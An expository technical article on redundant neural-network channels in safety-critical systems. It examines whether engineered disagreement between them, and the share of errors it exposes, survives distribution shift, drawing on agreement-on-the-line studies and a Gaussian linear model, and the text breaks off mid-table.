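# Does engineered disagreement between neural networks persist under distribution shift?

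## What does it mean for redundant networks to disagree?

Redundancy is a standard safety engineering technique in which several components perform the same task in parallel, so that a fault in one need not make the whole system fail. The best-known form in software is N-version programming, where separate teams write functionally equivalent programs to different designs. Engineers now also build redundant systems from neural networks, each of which is called a channel. They hope the channels will make mistakes on different inputs, so that one channel's mistake shows up as a difference between their answers. Developers can check this on test data before release, but it is much less clear what happens to the differences on other kinds of data.

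A simple case is an automated vehicle reading a traffic light. In the motivating example of the Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System*, the vehicle carries two cameras and two image classifiers. If both classifiers receive the same picture and one returns "red" while the other returns "green", at least one must be wrong, and a simple comparator can detect this without access to the true colour. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that a perception system has no ground truth to check against while it runs. It can detect its errors only indirectly, for example by comparing redundant predictions.

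Two copies of the same network would not help much. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, presented the same image to a trained digit classifier 10,000 times and got the same result every time, so two identical classifiers could differ only through a random hardware fault. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) likewise warns that identical copies could all fail in the same way. Developers therefore engineer diversity by varying the random initialisation, training data, architecture or training objective, and in some systems by giving each channel its own sensor.

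The choice of networks affects how often they are wrong together. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran pairs of object detectors on images from a simulated vehicle. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, which belong to the same family, were both wrong on about 16% of the objects in an average image (counting false detections as objects). FCOS and SSD, which differ in design, were both wrong on about 7%.

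### Voting and comparison

A system with three channels can vote, passing on the majority answer and discarding the odd one. This masks the error, and the system keeps running. With two channels there is no majority, so the system can only compare their answers. A mismatch reveals an error but not which channel made it, so the system then has to stop, wait or hand over to something else.

*SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) includes both arrangements in a catalogue of safety patterns for embedded processors. In its 2-of-2 pair, a fault in either channel appears as a disagreement, and the pair blocks the incorrect result. In its three-version system, the majority masks a fault in any single version. Both entries assume that a systematic fault, meaning a flaw built into a channel rather than a random hardware event, does not recur in the other channels, which is hard to ensure for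 neural networks.

Whether two or three redundant networks are safer depends on what happens when the system declines to answer. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) studied three traffic-sign classifiers with test accuracies between 92% and 96%. When all three are running, the system accepts an answer that at least two of them give. When only two are running and they disagree, it skips the decision. In a reliability model that also covers attacks on the networks and their periodic repair, the two-classifier system reached 96.7% and the three-classifier system 95.3%. Wen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the option of skipping, and add that the result does not hold where skipping is unsafe.

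Some systems compare redundant networks both to correct errors and to estimate confidence. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes three networks that each mark out the track ahead of a train. A pixel-by-pixel majority vote corrects some errors, and the system adjusts its overall confidence according to how well the three outlines match.

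### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a change between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). The term covers quite different events:

- Corruption degrades the input itself, through blur, for instance, or a change in brightness. CIFAR-10C, a test set of small photographs that *ALSA* (2025) uses, contains 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.
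- A new place or time changes what typical inputs look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
- A new mix of subgroups changes how often each kind of case occurs. A group that was rare in training may become common in use.
- Unseen classes are categories that did not exist in the training data at all.

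The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) divides distribution shift mainly into changed inputs, which it calls covariate shift, and new classes, which it calls concept or semantic shift. The distinction matters for redundant systems because, as Doran and Reif observe, most neural classifiers have no "don't know" output. When an object belongs to an unseen class, every channel without one will be wrong, however diverse the channels are. The comparator can detect the error only if the channels output different wrong labels.

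### How disagreement relates to error

A channel's accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right, and its error rate is the remaining share. The agreement between two channels is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, and their disagreement is the rest. An input on which all channels are wrong is a joint failure. If they are also wrong in the same way, it is a silent failure, because a comparison of their answers shows nothing. (Safety engineers also use the term "fail-silent", for a unit that stops giving output when it detects a fault. That is a safe outcome and should not be confused with a silent failure.)

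These quantities fit together exactly. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates of two channels, $b$ the rate of joint failures and $s$ the rate of silent failures. On a task with one correct answer per input, the channels can disagree in three ways:

- only channel 1 is wrong, which happens on a share $e_1 - b$ of inputs;
- only channel 2 is wrong, on a share $e_2 - b$;
- both are wrong but give different answers, on a share $b - s$.

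Adding these up gives the disagreement $d$:

$$d = e_1 + e_2 - b - s$$

Comparing the two channels misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer, so it exposes a share $1 - s/e_1$ of channel 1's errors.

Doran and Reif tested two of their convolutional networks, which differed in the number of bits per activation, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. One made 42 errors and the other 49. They gave the same wrong digit on 21 images and disagreed on 46. By the identity, both networks were wrong on 42 + 49 − 21 − 46 = 24 images. If they had erred independently, the expected number would have been about 0.2. Comparing their outputs exposed half of the more accurate network's errors.

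With two classes there is only one way to be wrong, so every joint failure is silent. Then $s = b$ and the identity shortens to $d = e_1 + e_2 - 2b$. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell) derives the same relation in terms of agreement, and points out that agreement, unlike error rates, is easy to estimate from unlabelled data. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) uses it in another form, in which the average error of the channels equals half their disagreement plus their joint failure rate. Only the disagreement can be measured on new data without labels, so the paper's bound on the error there has to use the joint failure rate from the old data. The bound scales that rate by a measure of how far the two distributions diverge, then adds a worst-case allowance for inputs that the old data never covered.

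With more classes, $s$ can lie anywhere between zero and $b$. If two networks each picked at random among three wrong options, a third of their joint failures would be silent, but the measured shares are higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on HELM, a multiple-choice benchmark with three wrong options per question, two language models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared wrong answers hurt voting as much as they hurt comparison. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

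Failing on the same inputs is thus different from giving the same wrong answer, and researchers measure the two separately. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses one measure for the overlap of misclassified images and another for how often two observers choose the same class when both are wrong. The study compared people with each other and with networks on distorted photographs. Between pairs of people, both measures fell as the distortion grew more severe, but under some distortions, at the most severe levels, the overlap of errors fell more sharply than the agreement on wrong labels.

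An object detector can fail by reporting nothing, so two detectors that both miss a pedestrian agree perfectly. Triage systems can fail in a similar way when two classifiers both wrongly label a case "normal". In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two classifiers both rated 25,642 cases normal, and 448 of those ratings were dangerous underestimates. Comparing the two classifiers' answers could not have flagged any of the 448, and the paper calls monitoring by disagreement "structurally blind" in such cases.

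### Three senses in which disagreement can persist

Suppose two channels label each input "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". On ID data, each errs on 5% of inputs, including 1% on which both err. After a shift, each errs on 20%. These error rates alone do not determine how disagreement changes, because the joint failure rate may be low or high.

| | Each channel errs | Both err (all silent) | Disagreement | Share of each channel's errors exposed |
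|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID data | 5% | 1% | 8% | 80% |
| Shifted data, small overlap | 20% | 4% | 32% | 80% |
| Shifted data, large overlap | 20% | 15% | 10% | 25% |

The question whether disagreement "persists" under shift runs together three questions that this example pulls apart.

Disagreement rises in both shifted cases, from 8% to 32% in one and to 10% in the other. But the rise to 10% is small for a fourfold increase in errors, and a monitor with a loose threshold would miss it. Disagreement can also fall while the channels get worse. If both erred on the same 18% of inputs, they would disagree on only 4%, half the in-distribution level.

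Another question is whether disagreement keeps pace with errors, so that comparing the networks still exposes the same share of them. With the small overlap, that share stays at 80%. With the large overlap, it drops to 25% even though disagreement goes up, so looking only at the direction of change would make this seem like a success.

Silent failures also become more common in both cases, rising from 1% to 4% in one and to 15% in the other. If a pair withholds its result whenever its networks disagree, silent failures are the only errors that get through, so their rate is the measure closest to actual harm. Even a pair whose disagreement rises in exact proportion to its errors lets through four times as many wrong answers as before.

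To keep the exposed share at 80%, the small-overlap case also needs the channels' errors to become less correlated under shift than they were in testing. On ID data, both channels erred on 1% of inputs, compared with the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. After the shift, the 4% in the table is what independent errors would produce (20% of 20%). If the correlation stayed the same instead, the joint failure rate would be about 6.5%, disagreement about 27% and the exposed share about 67%. By default, then, the exposed share falls somewhat, even if the shift doesn't make the same inputs hard for both channels.

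An engineer without labels cannot observe any of this directly. A disagreement rate of 10% could come from two channels that each err on 5% of inputs and never together, or equally from two that each err on 20% and are both wrong on 15%. Distinguishing these cases requires some further relationship between agreement and accuracy. On many shifts, agreement between networks falls in step with their accuracy, a pattern known as agreement-on-the-line.

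## What happens to agreement when accuracy falls on shifted data?

Agreement-on-the-line builds on an earlier finding about accuracy alone, called accuracy-on-the-line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 trained models on both ID test data and data from a shifted distribution. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model, and for many shifts the points fell close to a single rising line. Models generally lost accuracy after the shift, but those that did best on ID data still did best, and the line gave the size of each model's drop in accuracy.

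The points line up much better on the probit scale than in plain percentages. The probit of an accuracy is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches differences near the top: the step from 95% to 97.5% is as long as the step from 50% to about 62%. Plain percentages stop at 100%, so a straight line drawn in them would soon run off the chart. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the probit transform, $m$ for the slope and $c$ for the intercept, the line is

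$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) = m \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + c$$

Researchers usually measure how well such a line fits with R², the share of the variation in the OOD values that the line accounts for. It equals 1 when every point lies on the line. Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.995 across 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set built by closely following the procedure used for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. For satellite images taken in later years, R² was 0.984 across 162 models. These values are high partly because the plots include a wide range of models, so two models with similar ID accuracy can still differ somewhat on shifted data when R² is close to 1.

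Changing a model's hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on shifted data. Convolutional networks, nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines all fell on the same line. Models of different designs thus tend to lose similar amounts of accuracy if they start from the same level. Pretraining sometimes made a difference. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

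### Agreement follows the same line

Drawing the accuracy line takes labelled data from the shifted distribution, which engineers seldom have. Agreement needs no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, therefore repeated the exercise with pairs of networks. They took the neural networks from the earlier study's collection, at least 150 for each shift, and added 50 pretrained networks for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 collection alone held 467 networks in 36 architecture variants. Across more than 20 benchmarks, they plotted each network's accuracy and the agreement of randomly chosen pairs on the same probit axes. They state three properties:

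- When the accuracies fit a line closely (R² of at least 0.95), so do the agreements.
- When both fit closely, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
- When the accuracies fit a line poorly (R² of at most 0.75), so do the agreements.

The cut-offs are only a convenience. On the wider set of benchmarks, the two lines came closer together gradually as R² rose. These are the fits for the eight main shifts:

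| Shift | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Intercept: accuracy, agreement | R²: accuracy, agreement | 95% interval for the difference in slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new test set) | 0.842, 0.857 | −0.216, −0.205 | 0.999, 0.997 | −0.046 to 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new test set) | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 | −0.120 to −0.030 |
| ImageNetV2 (new test set) | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 | −0.072 to 0.061 |
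| CIFAR-10C, fog | 0.834, 0.870 | −0.228, −0.239 | 0.995, 0.996 | −0.077 to 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10C, snow | 0.762, 0.766 | −0.289, −0.266 | 0.974, 0.974 | −0.067 to 0.047 |
| fMoW (satellite images, later years) | 0.952, 0.954 | −0.163, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 | −0.042 to 0.030 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images, new hospital) | 0.373, 0.381 | 0.046, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 | – |
| iWildCam (camera traps, new locations) | 0.700, 0.411 | −0.037, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 | – |

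To test whether the slopes differ, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models, fitted both lines to each subset and recorded the accuracy slope minus the agreement slope. For five of the six shifts with a close fit, the 95% interval for this difference includes zero. The exception is CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line is reliably steeper than the accuracy line. The test is fairly lenient because subsets of ten give wide intervals and it doesn't compare intercepts.

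On all six shifts with a close fit, the agreement line is above the accuracy line when ID values exceed about 62%. In that range, agreement falls slightly less than accuracy.

The pattern also appeared outside image classification. Baek and colleagues took 99 question-answering models trained on Wikipedia passages and tested them on Amazon product reviews. They measured agreement between two models by scoring one model's answers as if the other's were correct, and the agreements fitted a line with an R² of 0.94.

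### From 5% disagreement to 11.4%

If the two networks in a pair of channels each have 95% ID accuracy and agree on 95% of ID inputs, both rates have a probit value of 1.645. The accuracy line fitted for CIFAR-10.1 takes this to 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169, or 87.9% accuracy. The agreement line takes it to 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, or 88.6% agreement. Each network's error rate therefore rises from 5% to 12.1%, and the pair's disagreement rises from 5% to 11.4%.

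Disagreement more than doubles here, growing almost as fast as the errors. But the identity from the previous section, $d = e_1 + e_2 - b - s$, shows that undetected errors grow too. The sum of the joint and silent failure rates, $b + s$, rises from 5% to 12.8%. If every joint failure is silent, the worst case, the silent failure rate rises from 2.5% to 6.4%.

A more diverse pair starts with an advantage. The table below compares this pair (A) with a pair (B) whose networks are equally accurate but agree on only 92% of ID inputs. The values come from the fitted lines, not from measurements of particular pairs. The exposed shares are lower bounds because, with ten classes, some joint failures would produce two different wrong labels, which would raise the real shares.

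| Data | Each network errs | Pair A disagrees | Errors exposed by A, at least | Pair B disagrees | Errors exposed by B, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID test data | 5% | 5% | 50% | 8% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.1% | 11.4% | 47% | 15.9% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 16.4% | 12.4% | 38% | 17.0% | 52% |

Pair B still disagrees more than pair A on both new test sets, so the extra diversity persists, but pair B loses more of its exposed share. Both pairs do worse on CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes differ. Errors there more than triple, while pair A's disagreement grows only about two and a half times. An engineer who took the 12.4% disagreement there as the error rate would underestimate the error rate by four percentage points.

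### Why the match was unexpected

As the previous section showed, error rates alone do not determine how often two networks disagree. Two networks that are each right on 87.9% of inputs could agree on anything from 75.8% to 100% of them. The fitted lines place agreement in a narrow part of the possible range for pairs at many levels of accuracy.

Earlier work offered only part of an explanation. Researchers had found that two networks with the same architecture and different random seeds agree about as often as they are right, provided that the ensemble's confidence matches its accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that most of their pairs did not have this equality, on either ID or shifted data. For these pairs agreement and accuracy differ, and yet both move along nearly the same line. Leaving the probit transform aside, this means that

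$$\text{mean OOD accuracy} - \text{OOD agreement} \approx m \cdot (\text{mean ID accuracy} - \text{ID agreement})$$

Two networks that disagree unusually often on test data for their accuracy should therefore also disagree unusually often after the shift. The slope is below 1 on all six shifts where the line fits closely, so the difference between this pair and others shrinks somewhat on the probit scale.

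The match held for pairs of networks with different architectures, and even for pairs of snapshots of a single network. Baek and colleagues trained one ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and saved its predictions every five passes through the training data. Agreement between pairs of these snapshots followed a line that matched the accuracy line, and the same happened with a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Snapshots from one training run have much in common, and nobody designed them to differ, so agreement-on-the-line is no evidence that a pair is diverse.

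High accuracy does not explain the match either, because pairs of poor networks also fell on the line. It might explain a match among very good networks, since any network's agreement with a perfect classifier equals its own accuracy.

Classical model families behaved differently from neural networks in this study. Baek and colleagues tested linear models, kernel machines, nearest neighbours, random forests and boosted classifiers, pairing each model with others from its own family. Their accuracies lay on the common line. For several families the agreements also formed a line, but its slope and intercept generally differed from those of the accuracy line. Random feature models came closest to matching, with similar slopes on some shifts such as CIFAR-10.2. Explaining why neural networks differed requires a theory of how their errors overlap, and the Gaussian model in the next section is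 one attempt.

Engineers can check without labels whether the agreements fall on a line, and then use that line to estimate accuracy, as Baek and colleagues do with their ALine methods. But a system with two channels gives only one point on the plot, so its engineers need more networks, or saved snapshots, to draw a line.

### Where the accuracy line breaks down

The line fails altogether on some shifts. In Camelyon17, a network decides whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. If a redundant pair contains one network at 50% and one at 95%, they must disagree on at least 45% of the images, which any monitor would detect. But two networks at 50% could agree on every image. An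 engineer cannot tell from tests on ID data which kind of pair the system has.

Noise was another exception. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs, the R² for accuracy was only 0.44. As their Gaussian theory had predicted, it rose when they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, reaching 0.93. Baek and colleagues repeated the comparison for agreement and also found a stronger trend with the matched noise.

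The trend can also reverse, with models that have higher ID accuracy doing worse on shifted data. This can happen when a feature that predicts the right answer in one distribution is misleading in the other. If cows stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand after the shift, a network that relies on the background gains ID accuracy but loses OOD accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversed trends on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. For Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks for one to ten passes through the data. More passes tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and reduce accuracy at the new hospital.

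Teney and colleagues saw the reversal most clearly in a second set of models, which they had trained with a penalty that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. When they pooled the ordinary models from all ten networks and kept only those trained for ten passes, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. They conclude that earlier studies missed reversed trends because those studies sampled too narrow a range of models. This is a concern for engineered diversity because the networks used to study agreement-on-the-line differ in architecture and training settings, but their developers did not train them to differ from one another.

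#### Accuracy on the wrong line

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced the reversal deliberately. Their first experiment used handwritten digits, with one label for digits below five and another for the rest. They randomly flipped some labels and coloured each digit so that its colour partly predicted its label. They then trained small networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested them on data with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when there was a lot.

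They found the same with more than 400 networks on satellite images, where the geographic region served as the misleading cue. The trend was negative when the training data contained wrong labels and the networks had memorised them. Without wrong labels, the trend was positive even with the misleading cue present. It also stayed positive, though weaker, when early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network prevented full memorisation.

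The accompanying theory explains the reversal through nuisance features, which are inputs with no bearing on the right answer. To fit a wrong label, a model has to put weight on such features. This costs little on ID data, but a shift can move many of them at once. Suppose a linear classifier uses $n$ nuisance features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift moves each feature by an independent random amount of spread $\sigma$, and on average pushes against the classifier with strength $\gamma$. If $C$ is the highest score the classifier gives to any unshifted input, and $C$ is at most $n\tau\gamma$, then the shift turns a positive answer into a negative one with probability at least

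$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

This approaches certainty as $n$ grows. More training data can make matters worse, because the same rate of label noise then means more wrong labels to memorise. In the paper's simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

#### How common are the exceptions?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading OOD datasets and found that most, taken whole, still show accuracy-on-the-line, a positive correlation between models' in-distribution and OOD accuracy. They regard this as a flaw in the datasets. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading features, and show that the correlation disappears when those conditions hold. The share of benchmarks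 with this correlation is therefore weak evidence of how often it would hold in use, since that share depends on which shifts the designers happened to choose.

A benchmark with a positive overall trend can also contain large subsets where the trend is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the OOD data for subsets in which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total. The largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of a set of online comments and a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% of a set of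 sketches.

A search for reversals can be expected to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using one group of models and measured the correlations on another. The negative correlation for chest X-rays remained when the two groups came from different architecture families, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets of the most often misclassified images showed almost no trend, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. They conclude that the familiar line can be an artefact of pooling unlike cases. A deployed system may well encounter one kind of case, such as infrared night photographs, far more often than it appears in the benchmark, which would make the line for the whole benchmark a poor guide.

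Teney and colleagues, Sanyal and colleagues, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compare accuracies in their main experiments and do not measure agreement. Their results therefore do not show whether agreement between networks also reverses or stays high while accuracy falls. The second outcome would be much worse for a redundant system.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, did measure agreement, on a milder kind of exception. They studied changes in the mix of subgroups, where a common group made up, for example, 90% of the training data and half of the shifted data. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In three datasets, a misleading cue predicted the label in training, such as an indoor background for cats and an outdoor one for dogs. In the other three, one group was rare but there was no misleading cue. Without the misleading cue, the accuracies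 formed a straight line on the probit scale, and agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly. With it, the accuracies followed a curve even on that scale. Agreement followed a similar but higher curve, so using it to predict accuracy would consistently give an overestimate.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the models all pick up the same misleading cue to some degree and so make similar errors. Suppose that both networks in a redundant pair have error rate $e$ on a two-class task after the shift, and that they agree more often than they are right, so their disagreement rate $d$ is less than $e$. Since $d = 2e - 2b$, the joint failure rate $b$ must exceed $e/2$. More than half of each network's errors are then silent, because the other network makes the same error and the two outputs agree.

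## Why would agreement and accuracy fall together?

*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) offers one explanation for why the two lines match. It reproduces the match with linear classifiers on two-class data with Gaussian noise, a setting simple enough that accuracy and agreement have exact formulas. This result was not obvious in advance, because Baek and colleagues' 2022 experiments had found matching lines for neural networks but generally not for linear models.

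### Two classes and two linear classifiers

In the model, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. The inputs of one class have the average $\mu$ and those of the other have $-\mu$, with Gaussian noise of covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma$ around each average. The factor $\sigma$ sets the overall size of the noise, and the matrix $\Sigma$ determines which features vary most and which vary together.

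A linear classifier with weights $w$ computes the score $w^\top x$ and answers according to its sign. Since a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, classifier $i$ is right with probability

$$\text{accuracy}_i = \Phi(z_i), \qquad z_i = \frac{w_i^\top \mu}{\sigma\sqrt{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the distance from a class's average score to the decision threshold, in units of the score's spread. It is also the classifier's accuracy on the probit scale, which is why straight lines appear on that scale.

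With two classes, classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $\Phi_2(a, b; \rho)$ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ fall below $a$ and $b$, then

$$\text{agreement} = \Phi_2(z_1, z_2; \rho) + \Phi_2(-z_1, -z_2; \rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter use the term "similarity score" for $\rho$, the correlation between the two classifiers' scores for a given true class. The classifiers err independently when $\rho = 0$ and, if they are equally accurate, always give the same answer when $\rho = 1$.

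### Shifts that only change the scale

The simplest shift moves the class averages closer together or makes the noise larger, without changing the direction of the averages or the shape of the noise. If the shift multiplies the averages by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, every $z_i$ becomes $m z_i$, with $m = \alpha/\gamma$. When shifted accuracy is plotted against original accuracy on the probit scale, all linear classifiers then lie exactly on a line of slope $m$ through zero (50% accuracy).

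Miller and colleagues had already proved a more general version for accuracy, in which the averages also move in a random direction. The deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it is small when inputs have many features. The proof requires the direction to be independent of the classifiers. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that moves their accuracies off the line.

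The similarity score stays fixed because $\Sigma$ has not changed. But agreement is a sum of two bivariate probabilities, and its probit does not reduce to a straight line. Whether agreement follows the accuracy line depends on $\rho$.

Take two classifiers with 95% ID accuracy and a shift with $m = 0.6$. Each classifier's $z$ falls from 1.645 to 0.987, so its accuracy falls to 83.8%. The formulas give these values for agreement:

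| Similarity score ρ | ID agreement | Agreement after the shift | Agreement the line predicts | Share of each classifier's errors exposed: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 95%, 84% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 76%, 60% |
| 0.9 | 96.4% | 91.3% | 85.9% | 36%, 27% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | – | 0%, 0% |

The last row has no prediction because the probit of 100% is infinite. Agreement is on the line at $\rho = 0.5$, below it for independent classifiers, and above it for very similar ones.

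In the model, agreement-on-the-line gives misleading estimates when channels are too independent or too alike, and the errors go in opposite directions. Suppose an engineer without labels estimates the line's slope from the pair's agreement and applies it to the 95% ID accuracy. With $\rho = 0$ the estimate is 77.8%, which is too low. With $\rho = 0.9$ it is 89.3%, five and a half points too high. This is an inference from a two-class model with linear classifiers, and nobody has measured it on redundant systems. If it carries over, the least diverse pairs produce the more dangerous error, which is overestimating accuracy.

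Even at $\rho = 0.5$, where agreement follows the line exactly, the share of errors that a comparison exposes drops from 76% to 60%.

### How similar the classifiers may be

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter searched numerically for the pairs whose agreement stays within 0.05 of the line on the probit scale (about 1.4 percentage points when agreement is near 80%). The search covered ID accuracies from 50% to 97.7% and values of $m$ from 0.2 to 0.9. They summarise the result in an approximate formula, in which $\rho$ has to lie within

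$$0.3\, z_1 z_2 (\sqrt{m} - 0.2) \pm \left[\,0.1m - 0.1m^2(1 - z_1)(1 - z_2) + 0.5m^3\right]$$

For two classifiers with 95% ID accuracy, this gives the following ranges:

| m | Accuracy after the shift | Similarity scores that fit the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93.1% | 0.19 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 90.6% | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 83.8% | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 74.5% | 0.29 to 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 62.9% | 0.18 to 0.22 |

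The ends of these ranges are approximate, and a closer approximation in the paper's appendix narrows the range for $m = 0.6$ to about 0.42 to 0.56. But the trend is clear, with almost any pair fitting under a mild shift and hardly any under a severe one. We can therefore infer little about how alike two networks are from a close match on mild benchmarks, and the match may not hold under a worse shift.

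Real classifiers fall inside such a range only if something keeps their similarity within bounds. To study this, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter imitate training from a random start. Each classifier in their collection is a mixture of the best possible classifier $w_*$ and a random direction $\epsilon_i$ at right angles to it:

$$w_i = a_i w_* + b_i \epsilon_i, \qquad a_i^2 + b_i^2 = 1$$

A small $a_i$ stands for a classifier early in training and $a_i = 1$ for a perfectly trained one. When the noise has the same size in every direction, two such classifiers have an expected similarity score of $a_1 a_2 = z_1 z_2 / z_*^2$, where $z_*$ is the probit accuracy of the best classifier.

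This makes similarity depend on the difficulty of the task. If the best possible accuracy is 99%, two classifiers at 95% have an expected similarity of 0.50, near the middle of the range for $m = 0.6$. If the best possible accuracy is 97.7%, their expected similarity is 0.68, which is too high. It would be at the centre of the range if the best possible accuracy were about 99.2%. Classifiers close to the best possible accuracy have little room to differ, because most of what each has learned is the same best solution.

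The scores of actual pairs also have to stay close to the expected score. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so they add little to the similarity. With 500 dimensions and an expected similarity of 0.5, a pair's score lies within about 0.06 of that value with at least 95% probability.

This fails when a few directions account for most of the noise. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are the variances along its main directions, and if they decay fast, each classifier's score depends mostly on its weights along the first few. Two random classifiers may then be very similar or very different by chance. In simulations with 500 features, similarity scores clustered tightly when all eigenvalues were equal and scattered widely when the $k$-th was proportional to $1/k^2$. Logistic classifiers trained by gradient descent from random starts behaved like the artificial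 mixtures in both cases.

### A test on CLIP features

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter then tested the link to eigenvalues on photographs. They used a version of CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images, to turn CIFAR-10 pictures into lists of features, and trained linear classifiers on those features. They evaluated the classifiers on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10C. On most corruptions, agreement fitted a line about as well as accuracy did, with an R² of 0.99 for both under fog, changed contrast and motion blur. On six corruptions, agreement fitted noticeably worse:

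| Corruption | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Speckle noise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |

As the theory predicts, the eigenvalues of the image features decayed faster under these corruptions than under the others. The fits were also weakest under the most severe shifts, where the accuracy line was least steep.

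Both reasons for a poor fit come from the theory, but they occur together here, so the test cannot separate them. These are also not pure scale shifts, since the accuracies would then lie exactly on a line. The mismatch is still in the less harmful direction, because an engineer who saw the scattered agreements would distrust an accuracy line that held fairly well.

### Shifts that change the shape of the noise

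Many shifts make some features noisier than others. This changes $\Sigma$ and therefore the similarity score, so two channels can become more alike or less alike even though their weights are unchanged.

Consider two classifiers that each add up two cues, one that both use and one of their own. All three cues are equally informative and have independent noise of equal size, so $\rho = 0.5$. Let each classifier be 95% accurate. Now suppose a shift quadruples the variance of either the shared cue or both private cues. The model's formulas give:

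| | Accuracy of each | ρ | Agreement | Share of errors exposed |
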